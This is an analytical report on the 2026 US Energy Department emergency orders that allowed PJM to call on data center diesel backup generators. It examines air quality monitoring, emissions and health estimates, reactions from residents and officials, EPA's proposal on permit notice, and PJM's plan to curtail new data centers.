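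This is good evidence that NO2 around the data centers is normally low, but it can't rule out high levels on a single evening. There were almost 3,800 hours between March and early August, so a statistic covering 98 percent of them leaves out the worst 75 or so. A plume lasting three to six hours could fall within those hours without changing the published statistics. The NO2 readings from the sensor beside the regulatory monitor also matched the monitor's poorly, accounting for only 17 percent of their variation. And DEQ describes Broad Run as a good upwind site, so the instrument there, the most reliable for NO2 in the area, often measures air before it reaches most of the data centers.

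The PM2.5 record has a worse gap, because DEQ threw out the regulatory monitor's particle data from 16 June to 14 July over instrument problems. There is therefore no official reading for 3 July, when people photographed dark smoke over the ACC9 data center. The sensors kept working, and they measure particles much better than they measure NO2. They showed higher PM2.5 around 4 July, which DEQ attributed to fireworks, but the daily averages stayed below 35 micrograms per cubic meter, the level of the federal daily standard.

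### Wildfire smoke from 15 to 17 July

The worst air of the month came two weeks later, with the wildfire smoke. On 17 July the Washington region reached Code Purple (Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, *Code Purple*, 2026). Most of Maryland reached it at about 9:45 that morning. *Dangerous air grips Maryland as wildfire smoke reaches near-record levels* (Pilsbury, 2026) quotes state meteorologist Joel Dreessen, who put the highest one-hour level at 255, compared with 279 during the 2023 Canadian fires. He expected the 24-hour average to pass the 2023 level. Ozone and the aftermath of the heat made the air worse.

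In Loudoun, the smoke produced the only daily PM2.5 averages above 35 micrograms per cubic meter since the sensors started. It also caused a spike in carbon monoxide.

PJM made no demand response call on those days, so data center generators probably ran little beyond routine tests. Smoke explains the close match between July's air quality and the dates of the federal orders, because the combined order was in force the whole time the smoke lasted.

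The early July readings are harder to explain, and nobody can assign a share of them to data centers. Maryland regulators' *Air Quality Progress in 2025* (Seaman and Smith, 2026) notes that ozone and the gases that form it can travel hundreds of miles. Pollution measured in Baltimore may therefore come as much from Ohio as from Virginia. Traffic, fireworks and power plants running beyond their permit limits also added pollution in the same few days. Separating out the generators' share would require a record of which engines ran and when, and no public record exists.

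### What a blackout would have emitted

PJM planned to call on the generators only when it was about to lower the voltage or cut customers off. Their exhaust should therefore be compared with the exhaust from a blackout, rather than with emissions on a day with no emergency. The exhaust from a blackout depends on which customers the utilities disconnected.

If the alternative was disconnecting the data centers, a call to run their generators would have added little or no pollution, because the same engines would have started anyway. Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'* quotes a Compass Datacenters executive warning of a plume from a Dominion outage that "you'll see from space". The engines might well have run longer after a disconnection than during a call, since data centers sometimes stay on generators for hours after a disturbance that lasted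 seconds, according to Latitude Media.

Utilities might instead have cut off homes and small businesses, few of which have generators. If they had cut 1,000 MW for four hours, and a tenth of that load had Tier 2 backup generators, those generators would have emitted about 3 tons of NOx. Calling on data centers to run their generators would have produced 28 tons, much of it near homes in Loudoun and Prince William counties.

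But 1,000 MW is also enough to supply about 250,000 homes in record heat, at 4 kilowatts per home for air conditioning and other uses. An emergency doctor in the Baltimore area told Pilsbury in mid-July that he had seen more hospitalizations for heatstroke in two weeks than in the past decade. Even if the COBRA-based estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 deaths is several times too low, one evening of diesel exhaust would very likely have done less harm than a blackout affecting that many homes.

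PJM could have called on the generators before it was certain to run short of power. The argument is weaker in that case, because some of the times the generators ran, there would have been no blackout without them. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary demand response, which PJM uses while it still has other options.

Data centers could also have helped without producing exhaust, by cutting their computing work or running on batteries. Main wants data centers to use batteries first in an outage, with cleaner diesel generators as backup. A typical lithium-ion system lasts four hours, the same length as the call in the example. In June 2025 such a system cost around $1,300 per kilowatt, compared with around $1,000 for a diesel generator.

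## What residents, environmental groups, officials and industry said

Most of the criticism of the July orders dates from 29 June to 2 July, before anyone knew whether PJM would call on the generators. By 7 July PJM had said publicly that it had not called on them. Most later commenters worried less about the heat wave than about how often such emergencies would recur.

### Diesel exhaust over the Fourth of July weekend

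Elena Schlossberg runs a grassroots group that opposes data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, which has 33 and 31 more on the way. "Nothing says life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness like breathing in diesel fumes," she told Wittenberg and Storrow for their 1 July article. Other neighbors were bracing for unhealthy air over the holiday.

David Masur, executive director of the PennEnvironment Research & Policy Center, a Pennsylvania environmental group, made much the same complaint that week. MyChesCo quoted him saying that people celebrating the country's 250th anniversary shouldn't have to choose between going outside and "facing the risk of dirty diesel generators belching pollution". The order he was objecting to was due to expire late on Friday 3 July, but that day Wright signed an extension that covered the Fourth.

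PJM responded that it would use the authority only "if necessary to avoid outages for residential and other customers", according to a statement quoted in *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues* (Beasley, 2026). The article came out on 5 July but still treated Thursday's heat as a forecast, so readers could easily have thought that the decision on the generators was still to come.

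Schlossberg's and Masur's warnings about the backup generator order did not come true, but the two were partly right about the exhaust. Customers' generators ran for demand response on 2 and 3 July, including the diesels that put dark smoke over Ashburn, and anyone downwind would have breathed the same fumes whichever program they ran under. Neither mentioned demand response in these comments, and the last-resort reply doesn't cover it.

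The holiday coverage also included Lowell, Massachusetts, where the order did not apply. In *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers*, O'Brien and Huamani (2026) reported that 82-year-old Eileen Castle, who lives there, had decided not to fill her swimming pool. The data center behind her house has diesel generators that give off fumes at unexpected times. Jeff Markley, chief executive of the company that owns the data center, said it had used the generators in an emergency only a handful of times and otherwise tests them weekly, one at a time, for about five minutes each.

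Both accounts may be accurate. Testing a generator for five minutes a week adds up to a little over four hours a year, but a site that tested 30 generators one after another would produce exhaust for two and a half hours every week.

In the same AP story, Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who studies the environmental effects of AI, said that if too many diesel generators started during a heat wave, it could be "a disaster for the local air quality". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, then presented this disaster on 2 July as the result of the PJM order and gave Lowell as an example. But Ren was describing a possibility, and Lowell is on New England's grid, which PJM doesn't run.

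Common Dreams also misreported a point about cancer. Wittenberg and Storrow had written that the order would let generators exceed their limits for emissions that EPA classes as a possible human carcinogen. Common Dreams wrote that the order allowed enough diesel exhaust for EPA to class it as a possible carcinogen, which wrongly implied that the classification depends on the amount.

Ren's warning is reasonable if many generators are called on at once. Running 1,000 MW of Tier 2 diesel generators for four hours would have raised Northern Virginia's daily NOx emissions more than 50% above normal, with much of the increase close to homes. It is hard to say whether that would be a disaster, because nobody has modeled it.

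### Running without time limits

Just before the Energy Department issued the order, the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, published a more detailed objection, *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026). The group warned that data centers could run Tier 2 diesels without time limits or the environmental protections that EPA and the states require.

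The group was right that the order set no limit on how many hours an engine could run. The only limits were the trigger (an EEA 3, or the moments before one) and the order's expiry date. The first order alone lasted 72 hours, more than the 50 hours a year that federal engine rules allow for local grid support. PJM held the authority for 336 hours in July, but an engine would probably have run for only a few of them, because an EEA 3 normally lasts hours.

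The claim about environmental protections was somewhat too broad. Owners still had to monitor their generators and keep records as far as they could, and PJM had to limit any running to the times it set. These requirements would not have reduced an engine's exhaust while it ran.

In Maryland, backup generators need an air permit but are exempt from the fuller review that a power plant goes through to get a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". The group said the exemption exists because data centers need generators quickly and regulators expect the generators to run rarely. It suggested that states reconsider the exemption if that expectation no longer holds.

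This is the group's best argument, and it doesn't depend on what happened in July. Air permits limit each site separately over a whole year, and they allow much more running than usually takes place. A few evenings of emergency running would fit within most sites' limits, but those limits don't show what the air would be like if hundreds of sites started their engines on the same hot evening. A fuller review could require someone to find out.

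### Noise and fumes in Sterling

The most specific complaint from a resident in July came from Greg Pirio, who lives near the Vantage VA2 data center in Sterling, Virginia. It was unrelated to the federal orders. Backup generators at the site ran for almost 24 hours from 16 to 17 July. Pirio told a local television station that he had measured 60 decibels at his property line; the county's nighttime limit is 55 (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). He left to stay with his daughter in another town, saying the air "was hurting my lungs".

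Vantage confirmed how long its backup generators had run and blamed a power failure. The site normally makes its own electricity with gas turbines, so the failure may have been on site rather than on the grid. The combined order was in force that week, but PJM hadn't called on anyone's generators.

The health effects of the fumes are hard to separate from those of the wildfire smoke, which pushed the Washington region to Code Purple on 17 July and could have hurt anyone's lungs. The noise is easier to attribute to the generators because the smoke did not add to it. Five decibels over the limit is about three times the permitted sound energy.

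Pirio complained by email to Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). Its director, Michael Rolband, answered that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" because the site was responding to an emergency that had taken its main power source offline. His answer is consistent with the federal engine rules, which set no time limit on running engines in an emergency. Pirio took the answer as proof that the system protects the companies' profits rather than the people living nearby.

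Koran Saines, the county supervisor for Sterling, said he would ask the Loudoun County board on 21 July to have its staff look for ways to regulate backup generators. A county rule might help in a case like Pirio's, but it would do much less during a federal call, because Section 202(c) protects a site that breaks a local environmental rule to obey a federal order.

DEQ has authority over a site that breaks its permit. In September it fined Microsoft over emissions violations at a data center, and Microsoft agreed to put $2.4 million toward an environmental project in Loudoun County, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations*. The gap Rolband described in answering Pirio is therefore limited to the rules for emergencies.

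The agency also faced criticism that month for how it handled health concerns. On 24 July, Wittenberg (2026), in *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns*, reported on DEQ's part in a dispute over gas turbines at data centers. Those turbines run all year, so the emails are not evidence of how DEQ viewed the emergency orders.

The main known responses from other regulators during the heat wave were more routine. Pennsylvania issued an ozone alert, Maryland's state meteorologist commented on the smoke, and EPA took the view that running generators under the federal orders counts as emergency use.

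### Notice and monitoring

John McAuliff, a state delegate from Loudoun County, had complained to Inside Climate News during the winter that nobody would tell people if every generator in Ashburn was on. The July orders did not address this. PJM posted its backup generator warnings by region, without naming sites, and its 27 June request to the Energy Department was briefly hard to find. The Center for Progressive Reform noted that PJM had posted the letter on its website and then removed it, although the request still appeared on PJM's emergency procedures page.

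A search found no statement on the July orders from the Southern Environmental Law Center or the Piedmont Environmental Council, although both had opposed Virginia's planned outage memo the year before. On 10 July the council did post *Heat wave, data centers’ huge demand push regional power grid* (Ransom, 2026), whose title describes the grid as pushed "to the brink" by the heat wave and data center demand.

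The Piedmont Environmental Council's standing complaint, made in *Join Us for a Q&A on Our New Vantage Data Center*, is that neither DEQ nor the Washington area's council of governments has provided any public monitoring or modeling of how on-site generation affects health. That is no longer quite true of monitoring, because DEQ's sensors around Ashburn and Sterling have been running since March, but it still seems to be true of modeling.

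An elementary school in Ashburn has 11 data centers within half a mile, with up to 264 diesel generators between them. In November, after NBC News reported on the school, Stephen Fong, an engineering professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, said that the number of generators and how often they run are not publicly known. He wanted continuous monitoring there, according to All Virginia News' *Report raises air-quality questions for Ashburn school ringed by 11 data centers* (2026). Permits can be used to estimate the number of generators, though published totals disagree, but not how often they run.

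Fong also calculated that one generator at full capacity emits more pollution than 100 tractor-trailers. This is plausible for NOx. A 2.5 MW unit at the Tier 2 limit emits about 16 kilograms of NOx and hydrocarbons an hour, so the comparison holds if the average truck emits less than 160 grams an hour. But the generators near the school rarely run at full capacity.

### The case for the orders

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the orders as protection against blackouts. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), issued on 30 June, he called affordable, reliable and secure power in PJM's territory "non-negotiable". As in January, the department put the cost of outages at $44 billion a year and did not mention diesel exhaust.

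The $44 billion figure is a poor guide to what the orders could achieve because it covers every outage in the country, and most outages come from storms and local equipment failures that backup generation at data centers would not prevent. The department left the best answer to Schlossberg and Masur out of its release, which is that a large blackout in such heat would very likely have done more harm than an evening of diesel exhaust.

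Wright blamed the tight supply on the Biden administration's "energy subtraction policies", while many critics blamed data centers. The weather also contributed. PJM had expected a summer peak of 156 GW, but by 1 July it was forecasting around 166 GW, according to Wittenberg and Storrow. PJM spokesman Daniel Lockwood attributed the higher forecast to the heat. Data centers had already raised demand before the heat wave, but they hadn't added 10 GW since the spring.

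Aaron Tinjum, vice president of energy at the Data Center Coalition, said on 1 July that its members would work with utilities and grid operators, "using backup power if directed and where appropriate". The order was stricter. If PJM directed a site to run its generators, it had to do so whether or not the site's operator thought this appropriate. Tinjum did not discuss cost or pollution in the statement.

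In the last week of July, Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, called the emergency orders "probably a win-win" (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). Running generators may cost a data center money, he said, but it avoids outages and the bad publicity that would follow if homes lost power while data centers stayed on the grid.

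This is a fair account of the bargain between data centers and other electricity customers, but it leaves out the customers next to the generators, who also get the exhaust. Hoplamazian raised that objection directly afterwards, adding that emissions in emergencies don't count toward a site's limits. That claim matches the Energy Department's February ruling for generators running under a federal order. It is too broad for an ordinary outage like the one in Sterling, where the hours the generators run and the fuel they burn can still count toward a cap in the site's state permit.

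Fuel would probably not have been the main expense, given the price of grid power on 2 July. Owners would have more reason to worry about an engine failing to start or using up the fuel before a real outage.

Junbo Zhao, who studies power systems at Dartmouth, doubted that data centers and grid operators were ready to work together. He told Hoplamazian that data centers run their buildings and grid operators try to guess the effect on reliability, without "dedicated coordination with each other". In a recent example a week earlier, data centers in northern Virginia had dropped off the grid without warning. Tinjum had promised cooperation, but nothing that happened in July tested that promise.

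### Praise for PJM

Mark Christie, a Republican who served on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and earlier regulated utilities in Virginia, spoke to Storrow after the outcome was known. "I want to praise PJM," he said in an article of 7 July, adding that he very rarely did so. He said the grid had faced a tremendous challenge and PJM had met it.

PJM mostly deserves the praise for reliability. On a record day with several plants down, it did not cut off customers or use its last resort. ReliabilityFirst, the regional reliability body, also called PJM's performance successful and recorded some of what it required. According to Hanson, PJM cut its exports to the Midwest and other areas, and for a time on 3 and 4 July it imported more power than it exported. PJM also needed power plants to run beyond their permit limits, which Christie's comment to Storrow didn't address.

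Christie was much less optimistic about the future. He said Dominion was trying to connect 70 GW of data center load, and with that added to a heat wave like this one, "you're nowhere near meeting demand". Seventy gigawatts is nearly three times the record demand Dominion's zone set on 3 July. Developers often request connections they never use, so the real increase will probably be smaller, but even a quarter of the 70 GW would be a serious problem.

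### Is emergency running becoming routine?

Schlossberg's concern shifted within days. After the smoke over Ashburn, she told Business Insider that the region was "normalizing" the use of diesel to protect its grid, and called diesel "18th-century electricity", though the diesel engine was patented in the 1890s. The Center for Progressive Reform had already predicted that emergency orders for backup generators would become the norm unless someone intervened.

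The group argued that demand is growing faster than supply. It cited projections of 65 GW of new demand in PJM over the next decade, mostly from data centers, and PJM's failure the previous December to secure enough capacity to meet its reliability target. PJM's staff accept much of this. Dajewski, its dispatch manager, said on 9 July that the capacity position "continues to be an area of concern", according to Micek.

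Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, told Wittenberg and Storrow that even a modest rise in baseline temperature makes extreme heat much more frequent. Richard Glick, a Democrat and former FERC chairman, complained to Storrow that the debate over data centers had drawn attention away from this.

Federal officials have also described the generators as if they were more than a last resort. The Energy Department's 30 June release referred to 35 GW of "unused backup generation". Its acting under secretary, Alex Fitzsimmons, told Inside Climate News in January that backup power could stabilize the grid "and save costs for American families". Saving money is a reason to run generators often, not only when a blackout is minutes away.

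By late July the department had authorized backup generation for PJM and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) six times since May, counting extensions. PJM hadn't used it, and SPP told Hoplamazian that it hadn't either. That removes most of the doubt about SPP's July orders, although the second ran until 3 August. The Center for Progressive Reform wrote that generators would be "directed to run" for the third time that year, but no generators had yet run under the orders it was counting.

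This answer works for the federal orders but not for demand response, where generators are running more often. PJM has called on demand response more often since the start of 2025 than in the whole decade before, and some participating customers respond by running diesel generators. If Schlossberg's complaint about normalizing diesel is right, this is the best evidence for it. The site she complained about was running its generators for demand response.

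Critics disagree about what should happen instead. Before the heat peaked, Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) thought PJM would probably get through it, but he objected that data centers had brought the region to a point "where luck matters". He told Condon (2026), in *Amid high heat, power demand in PJM territory could set records*, that data centers that don't bring enough supply of their own "have to be the ones who get turned off".

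A data center that loses grid power will normally start its diesel generators, so Rutigliano's rule could produce the exhaust that Masur objected to. To avoid this, NRDC wants data centers to install many more batteries. The Center for Progressive Reform wants them to build their own renewable supply. It also criticized a proposed scheme for cutting off data centers early in a shortage, complaining that PJM staff had made it voluntary and that the industry wanted to keep backup generation as an option within it. Zhao preferred more power plants and better technology for managing congested lines. All of these alternatives to the diesels already installed would take years.

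PJM has since moved toward Rutigliano's position. It planned rules for shutting off some data centers when power is short, to take effect in mid-2027, according to NRDC's *PJM Plan Would Improve Grid Reliability, but Not Electricity Prices*. In a version Hoplamazian described, PJM could force large customers that hadn't brought their own supply to use less power or switch to their backup generators. Such a rule alone would not excuse anyone from an air permit, since that protection comes from Section 202(c). A site with only Tier 2 diesels might therefore have to cut its computing, argue that being disconnected counts as an emergency, or hope for another federal order.

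## August to December 2026: repeated orders and changing permit rules

After July, the Energy Department gave PJM authority over backup generators three more times, during two hot spells in September and a warm week in October. PJM did not use it. The last of these orders expired on 16 October, and the department had not issued another by the end of November.

### Nine orders for PJM

Souder, PJM's head of system operations, called the October order the ninth of the year. That count includes two extensions. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists seven separate orders that covered backup generators in PJM, plus the extensions in January and July:

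| | Order | In force (2026) | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202-26-06 | from 26 January | Winter storm |
| 2 | 202-26-06A (extension) | to 2 February | Winter storm |
| 3 | 202-26-23 | 18 to 20 May | Early heat, plants out for maintenance |
| 4 | 202-26-33 | 30 June to 3 July | Heat wave |
| 5 | 202-26-33A (extension) | 3 to 7 July | Heat wave |
| 6 | 202-26-35 | 14 to 21 July | Heat wave |
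| 7 | 202-26-41 | 1 to 8 September | Heat, exports, limits on power lines |
| 8 | 202-26-45 | 17 to 18 September | Late hot weather |
| 9 | 202-26-50 | 13 to 16 October | Plants and lines out for maintenance, warm weather |

PJM held the authority for about five weeks in all. The three orders since July also let listed power plants exceed their permit limits.

In his request of 1 September, Bryson forecast demand of about 152,000 MW, roughly 16,000 MW below the preliminary record of 2 July. He expected about 15,000 MW of generation to be out of service. PJM also had to export power to hotter regions to the south and west. PJM's northern areas had cooled and had spare power, but the lines to carry it south were constrained. PJM was considering a demand response call in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones, the area it had been most worried about on 2 July.

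Bryson had asked in May and June for express permission to disconnect large customers. In September he asked only that utilities be able to take "lawful actions" to help customers bring their generators online, so PJM seems to have dropped the idea of disconnecting customers by force. He also asked that hours, fuel and emissions under the order not count toward rolling permit limits, citing the department's February ruling. That request covered only the listed power plants, although the ruling's reasoning seems to apply to backup generators too.

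Generator outages were the main reason for the October order. Souder described the temperatures as unseasonably warm but not extreme. More than 61,000 MW of generation was out of service, over three times as much as at the peak on 2 July, which left PJM with 66 percent of its fleet. More than two-thirds of those outages were for planned maintenance or construction. PJM had already persuaded owners to bring back about 10,000 MW, and was reluctant to recall more because plants need the work before winter. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) also mentions numerous transmission lines out for planned work.

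PJM used to rely on mild weather in spring and fall to do this work. Souder wrote that data centers have made this harder, because they use about as much power in October as in July. PJM also has to take lines out of service to upgrade them. Souder expected the emergency procedures to continue until enough new plants and lines are running, which he did not think would happen soon.

PJM could therefore need backup generators in any season. In October, the same exhaust would form less ozone because sunlight is weaker, but people near the generators would breathe just as much soot and NO2.

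### No first use in November

Souder said on 15 October, a day before the order expired, that PJM had never used the authority. Nothing suggests that PJM used it on the last day, and PJM has had no such authority since.

The department issued two orders for PJM in November, but neither covers customers' generators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026) concerns a single power plant unit, Wagner 4 near Baltimore, although its title is much like those of the summer announcements. PJM had used up the unit's remaining operating hours in the summer heat. The other order keeps two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania available.

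Other grid operators also kept requesting orders. The department extended the Southwest Power Pool's order to 10 August and twice in September gave Duke Energy authority over backup generators in the Carolinas. Counting extensions, it issued 11 orders covering backup generators between 30 June and 12 October: six for PJM, three for the Southwest Power Pool and two for Duke. It is unclear whether Duke used either of its September orders. The department's list describes Duke's July order as covering "specified units" and does not mention backup generation, so that order probably gave Duke no authority over data centers.

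Demand response is still the more likely reason for a data center to run its diesel generators when the grid is short of power. PJM called for demand response on nine days in 2026 up to mid-October, including 13 and 14 October. Some participating customers presumably started generators under their ordinary permits.

### EPA's proposal on public notice

The emergency orders did not change data centers' air permits, but EPA wants to change how states issue them. On 1 July, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin signed a proposal to end the federal requirement for public notice and comment on "minor source" permits. EPA published the proposal on 7 July, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Revise Public Participation Rules for Minor Air Quality Decisions* (2026).

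Caps on hours, fuel or emissions make many data centers minor sources, even with dozens of large diesels on site. Federal rules currently require a state to notify the public and take comments for 30 days before it approves a minor-source permit. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) would let state and local agencies decide "whether, when, and to what extent" the public takes part.

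EPA argues that Congress treated large and small sources differently. The Clean Air Act has detailed permit programs for major sources, but for other sources it requires states to regulate construction "as necessary" to meet air quality standards. EPA points out that this doesn't require a minor source program to use permits, and concludes that states can decide how much public involvement they need.

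EPA (2026) also said in its announcement that minor sources generally have low emissions and limited environmental impact, and that notices and comment periods therefore only slow projects down. It added that the proposal does not change emission standards.

The Sierra Club objected that a cluster of data centers can hold many minor source permits, which hides their combined pollution. Jeremy Fisher, a senior advisor at the group, said the plan could "silence communities" concerned about diesel generators. He wanted technology companies to ask the administration to withdraw it.

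EPA is right that most data centers' generators emit little in a normal year. But the Sierra Club is also right that residents can learn very little from the word "minor" about what would happen if every generator nearby ran at once. The group's headline, which calls the proposal an "Air Pollution Exemption", is misleading because the proposal would exempt permits from a notice requirement, and the generators would still have to meet the same limits.

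The final rule also would not change anything in Virginia by itself. States could keep their current notice rules, and a state that wanted to drop them would have to amend its EPA-approved air quality plan. EPA therefore argued that the change would not harm anyone who relies on the current system. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, disputed this, saying the public relies heavily on being able to take part. It also complained that EPA had not published the data behind its claims.

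EPA had said it would hold an online hearing if anyone asked for one, and the Sierra Club announced one for 22 July. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA had received more than 4,200 comments by the time the comment period closed on 21 August.

*Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) described some of them. The American Petroleum Institute supported EPA's reading of the law. South Carolina's environmental agency opposed an "across-the-board public notice mandate". Ohio's agency, which takes comments for 30 days on all its construction permits, said it could continue to do so but wanted the option of a simpler process for minor permits. A group of 193 local organizations wrote that they often learn of a polluting project only when construction has begun.

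EPA was finalizing the rule at the end of August but had not issued it by 6 October. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 15 October, and nothing suggests that EPA has finalized it since.

(The second Jones article also dates EPA's clarification of the 50-hour allowance for emergency engines to May 2026. This is probably the guidance that EPA issued in May 2025, and the allowance itself appears unchanged.)

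### Generators without a permit in Covington, Georgia

Enforcement can depend heavily on public notice. In November 2025, for example, Georgia's Environmental Protection Division posted a federally required notice about a data center project in Covington, southeast of Atlanta. The notice led Sustainable Newton, a small local nonprofit, to look into the project.

In mid-June 2026 its president, Maurice Carter, heard about construction, drove to the site and took photographs. Activists then sent the state drone images showing that the developer, ServerFarm, had installed 36 of the 37 diesel backup generators listed in its permit application, although it had no air permit. Another company, VoltaGrid, was installing gas generators next door, also without a permit. It planned to use 33 of them, with a combined capacity of 90 MW, to power the data center until the site could connect to the grid.

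In July the state issued VoltaGrid a stop-work order concerning the gas generators. At the end of August the state was still investigating both companies and could fine them, according to Rives. There is no report that the diesels had run, and the violation was installing them too early.

Carter said EPA's proposal could make it harder for groups like his to get such notices. That seems right. The state acted only after residents sent it photographs, and they knew about the project from a notice that EPA would make optional. Georgia might keep posting notices, but federal rules would no longer require it to.

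A separate EPA proposal from May would let developers start more construction before they have a major source permit. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) says it covers parts of a project that don't emit pollution. Jones gives wiring, piping and cement pads as examples. ServerFarm could not have used the proposal to justify installing diesel engines, because they emit pollution.

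The Covington groups also want the state to put the diesel and gas generators under one major source permit, because the generators serve a single facility. The state was considering two minor permits. On 28 August, North Carolina regulators rejected a similar argument and approved two permits for a $10 billion data center. If regulators generally allow separate permits, a site can keep each set of generators below the threshold for major source review even if the combined total is above it.

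The groups have also argued that VoltaGrid needs approval from Georgia's utility regulator, which scheduled a hearing for 9 December. VoltaGrid denies that it is a retail electricity supplier. South Carolina's utility regulators turned down a similar appeal in August.

### Virginia's standards for new generators

Virginia has moved to restrict the dirtiest engines, but apparently only new ones. John McAuliff, the state delegate who wanted public notice of generator use, also introduced a bill on emission standards. Energy Storage Wire's *Thousands of Diesel Generators, Zero Battery Requirements* (2026) reports that the amended bill required the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to deny air permits from July 2026 for generators that don't meet Tier 4 standards. Oil & Gas Watch later reported that data centers had "raced to beat" Virginia's new clean air law, which implies that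 some version of the restriction passed.

The ban on new permits probably doesn't affect Tier 2 generators that already have one, since there would be little reason to rush to apply if it did. A bill by state senator Danica Roem would have required owners to retrofit their existing generators, but legislators reduced it to a study. They also turned an enforcement bill by delegate Elizabeth Guzman into a one-year study of emissions, and dropped proposals to require batteries.

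The law is less clear about two groups in between: generators whose owners had applied for permits before July but had not received them by then, and new engines that replace old ones at an existing site. The pending applications alone covered 2.8 GW. DEQ has also been revising its exhaust-control standards for data center generators, and the revised standards could cover some of the same engines.

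McAuliff called the amended legislation "a very good first step" but probably not the last. Its effect on an emergency call would be small at first because existing Tier 2 engines would stay in place. These total roughly 19 GW if about 70 percent of Virginia's 27 GW of permitted diesel capacity is Tier 2. Adding cleaner generators would only reduce their share of the fleet. PJM issues its warnings by region, so a call could reach both old and new sites.

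Roem argued for stricter rules by saying that if all the data centers ran on generators at once, "there is not enough hospitals in the entire state". That is almost certainly an exaggeration for a single evening. Even if all 11,000 MW of data center load in PJM switched to Tier 2 diesels for four hours, scaling up the Sierra Club's health estimate gives about two to four deaths. This crude estimate could easily be too low, but it would have to be too low by an enormous factor for Roem to be right.

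### PJM's plan to curtail new data centers

PJM wants new data centers to cut their demand much earlier in a shortage than the federal orders would require. It filed the plan, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 13 August. It is unclear whether FERC has ruled on the plan.

From 1 June 2027, the plan would apply to new large loads that have not arranged new power supply to match their demand. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) describes how it would work:

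- In a shortage, PJM would tell each affected zone how many megawatts to cut, in proportion to its share of new large load without new supply.
- States and local utilities would decide which customers make the cuts.
- The cuts would come before PJM calls pre-emergency demand response.
- PJM would ask only for the megawatts it needs, so many sites might keep running.

The curtailment plan defines a large load as a site with at least 50 MW in total, even if that load is split among several connections within a mile of each other. PJM's June request to the Energy Department counted each connection separately, so it seemed to leave out some campuses that the plan would cover.

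A data center could avoid these cuts by building or contracting for new supply, which doesn't have to be next to the site. It could also be covered by a one-time purchase of new capacity that PJM is organizing. PJM proposed the purchase after its July capacity auction fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity needed for 2028/2029.

FERC approved only part of the plan for that purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed taking offers (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November PJM might buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland 2026). Under PJM's original proposal, areas with higher growth forecasts would have paid more, so utilities had some reason to forecast less. If the new forecasts turn out too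 low, more data centers could arrive without their own supply and face curtailment.

### Would curtailment mean more diesel exhaust?

The plan would probably lead new data centers to run their generators. A data center that has to reduce its use of grid power can cut its computing, use batteries or start its generators. Most operators would rather keep their computers running, and the plan would apply to them earlier in the day than a federal call would.

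During the heat wave on 2 July, PJM's warning about backup generators lasted less than three hours, but its demand response calls lasted about eight. A new data center curtailed throughout those calls could have run its generators for eight hours or more. Much of the exhaust would have come out in the afternoon sun, when it forms the most ozone.

The new sites should have cleaner engines, at least in Virginia. If 1,000 MW of Tier 4 generators ran for eight hours, they would emit about 6 tons of NOx. The same capacity of Tier 2 generators would emit about 28 tons, nearly five times as much, in four hours.

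Other states may still allow new Tier 2 emergency engines, but it is doubtful that owners could use them when curtailed. The plan would not waive any air permit. If a utility disconnected a site, the owner could argue that it had lost its normal supply, which the federal engine rules treat as an emergency. The argument is much weaker if the site stays connected and its operator chooses to run diesel generators rather than reduce computing. In Virginia, an owner who had accepted the risk of curtailment would also struggle to call a curtailment "reasonably unforeseeable".

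The plan would reduce exhaust elsewhere. If new data centers cut their demand first, PJM would need less demand response from customers with older diesels and would be less likely to call on every data center at once. But generators at new sites would probably run more often. Total exhaust would depend mostly on how many new sites cut computing or install batteries instead.

PJM also proposed a registry of large loads that would include how much backup generation each site has. PJM would publish totals where confidentiality rules allow. The registry would help establish how many megawatts a call could free up, but neighbors could not use it to find out which engines were running.

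### What batteries and cleaner engines would cost

A four-hour battery would have covered the emergency that PJM feared on 2 July, since PJM's warning lasted less than three hours. The longest demand response call on 3 July ran for up to six and a quarter hours, so a site relying on that battery would also have had to cut its power use by about a third.

For short outages, batteries cost moderately more than diesel generators. At the June 2025 prices of $1,300 per kilowatt for a four-hour battery and $1,000 for a diesel generator, a 60 MW data center would pay $78 million instead of $60 million. But a diesel generator can run for days if someone keeps refilling the tank. Covering 24 hours would take six times as many batteries and cost about $7,800 per kilowatt.

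Energy Storage Wire argues that four hours of battery power covers the vast majority of outages, which is roughly consistent with Virginia's finding that nearly all minor outages at data centers last one to five hours. But data centers buy backup power mainly for the rare long outage, so few would give up their diesels. It would be more realistic to use batteries to support the grid and keep the diesels for long outages.

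The site would then pay for both systems, and its operator would have to be willing to drain the battery when a blackout is most likely. If the grid failed an hour later, the diesels would still have to start.

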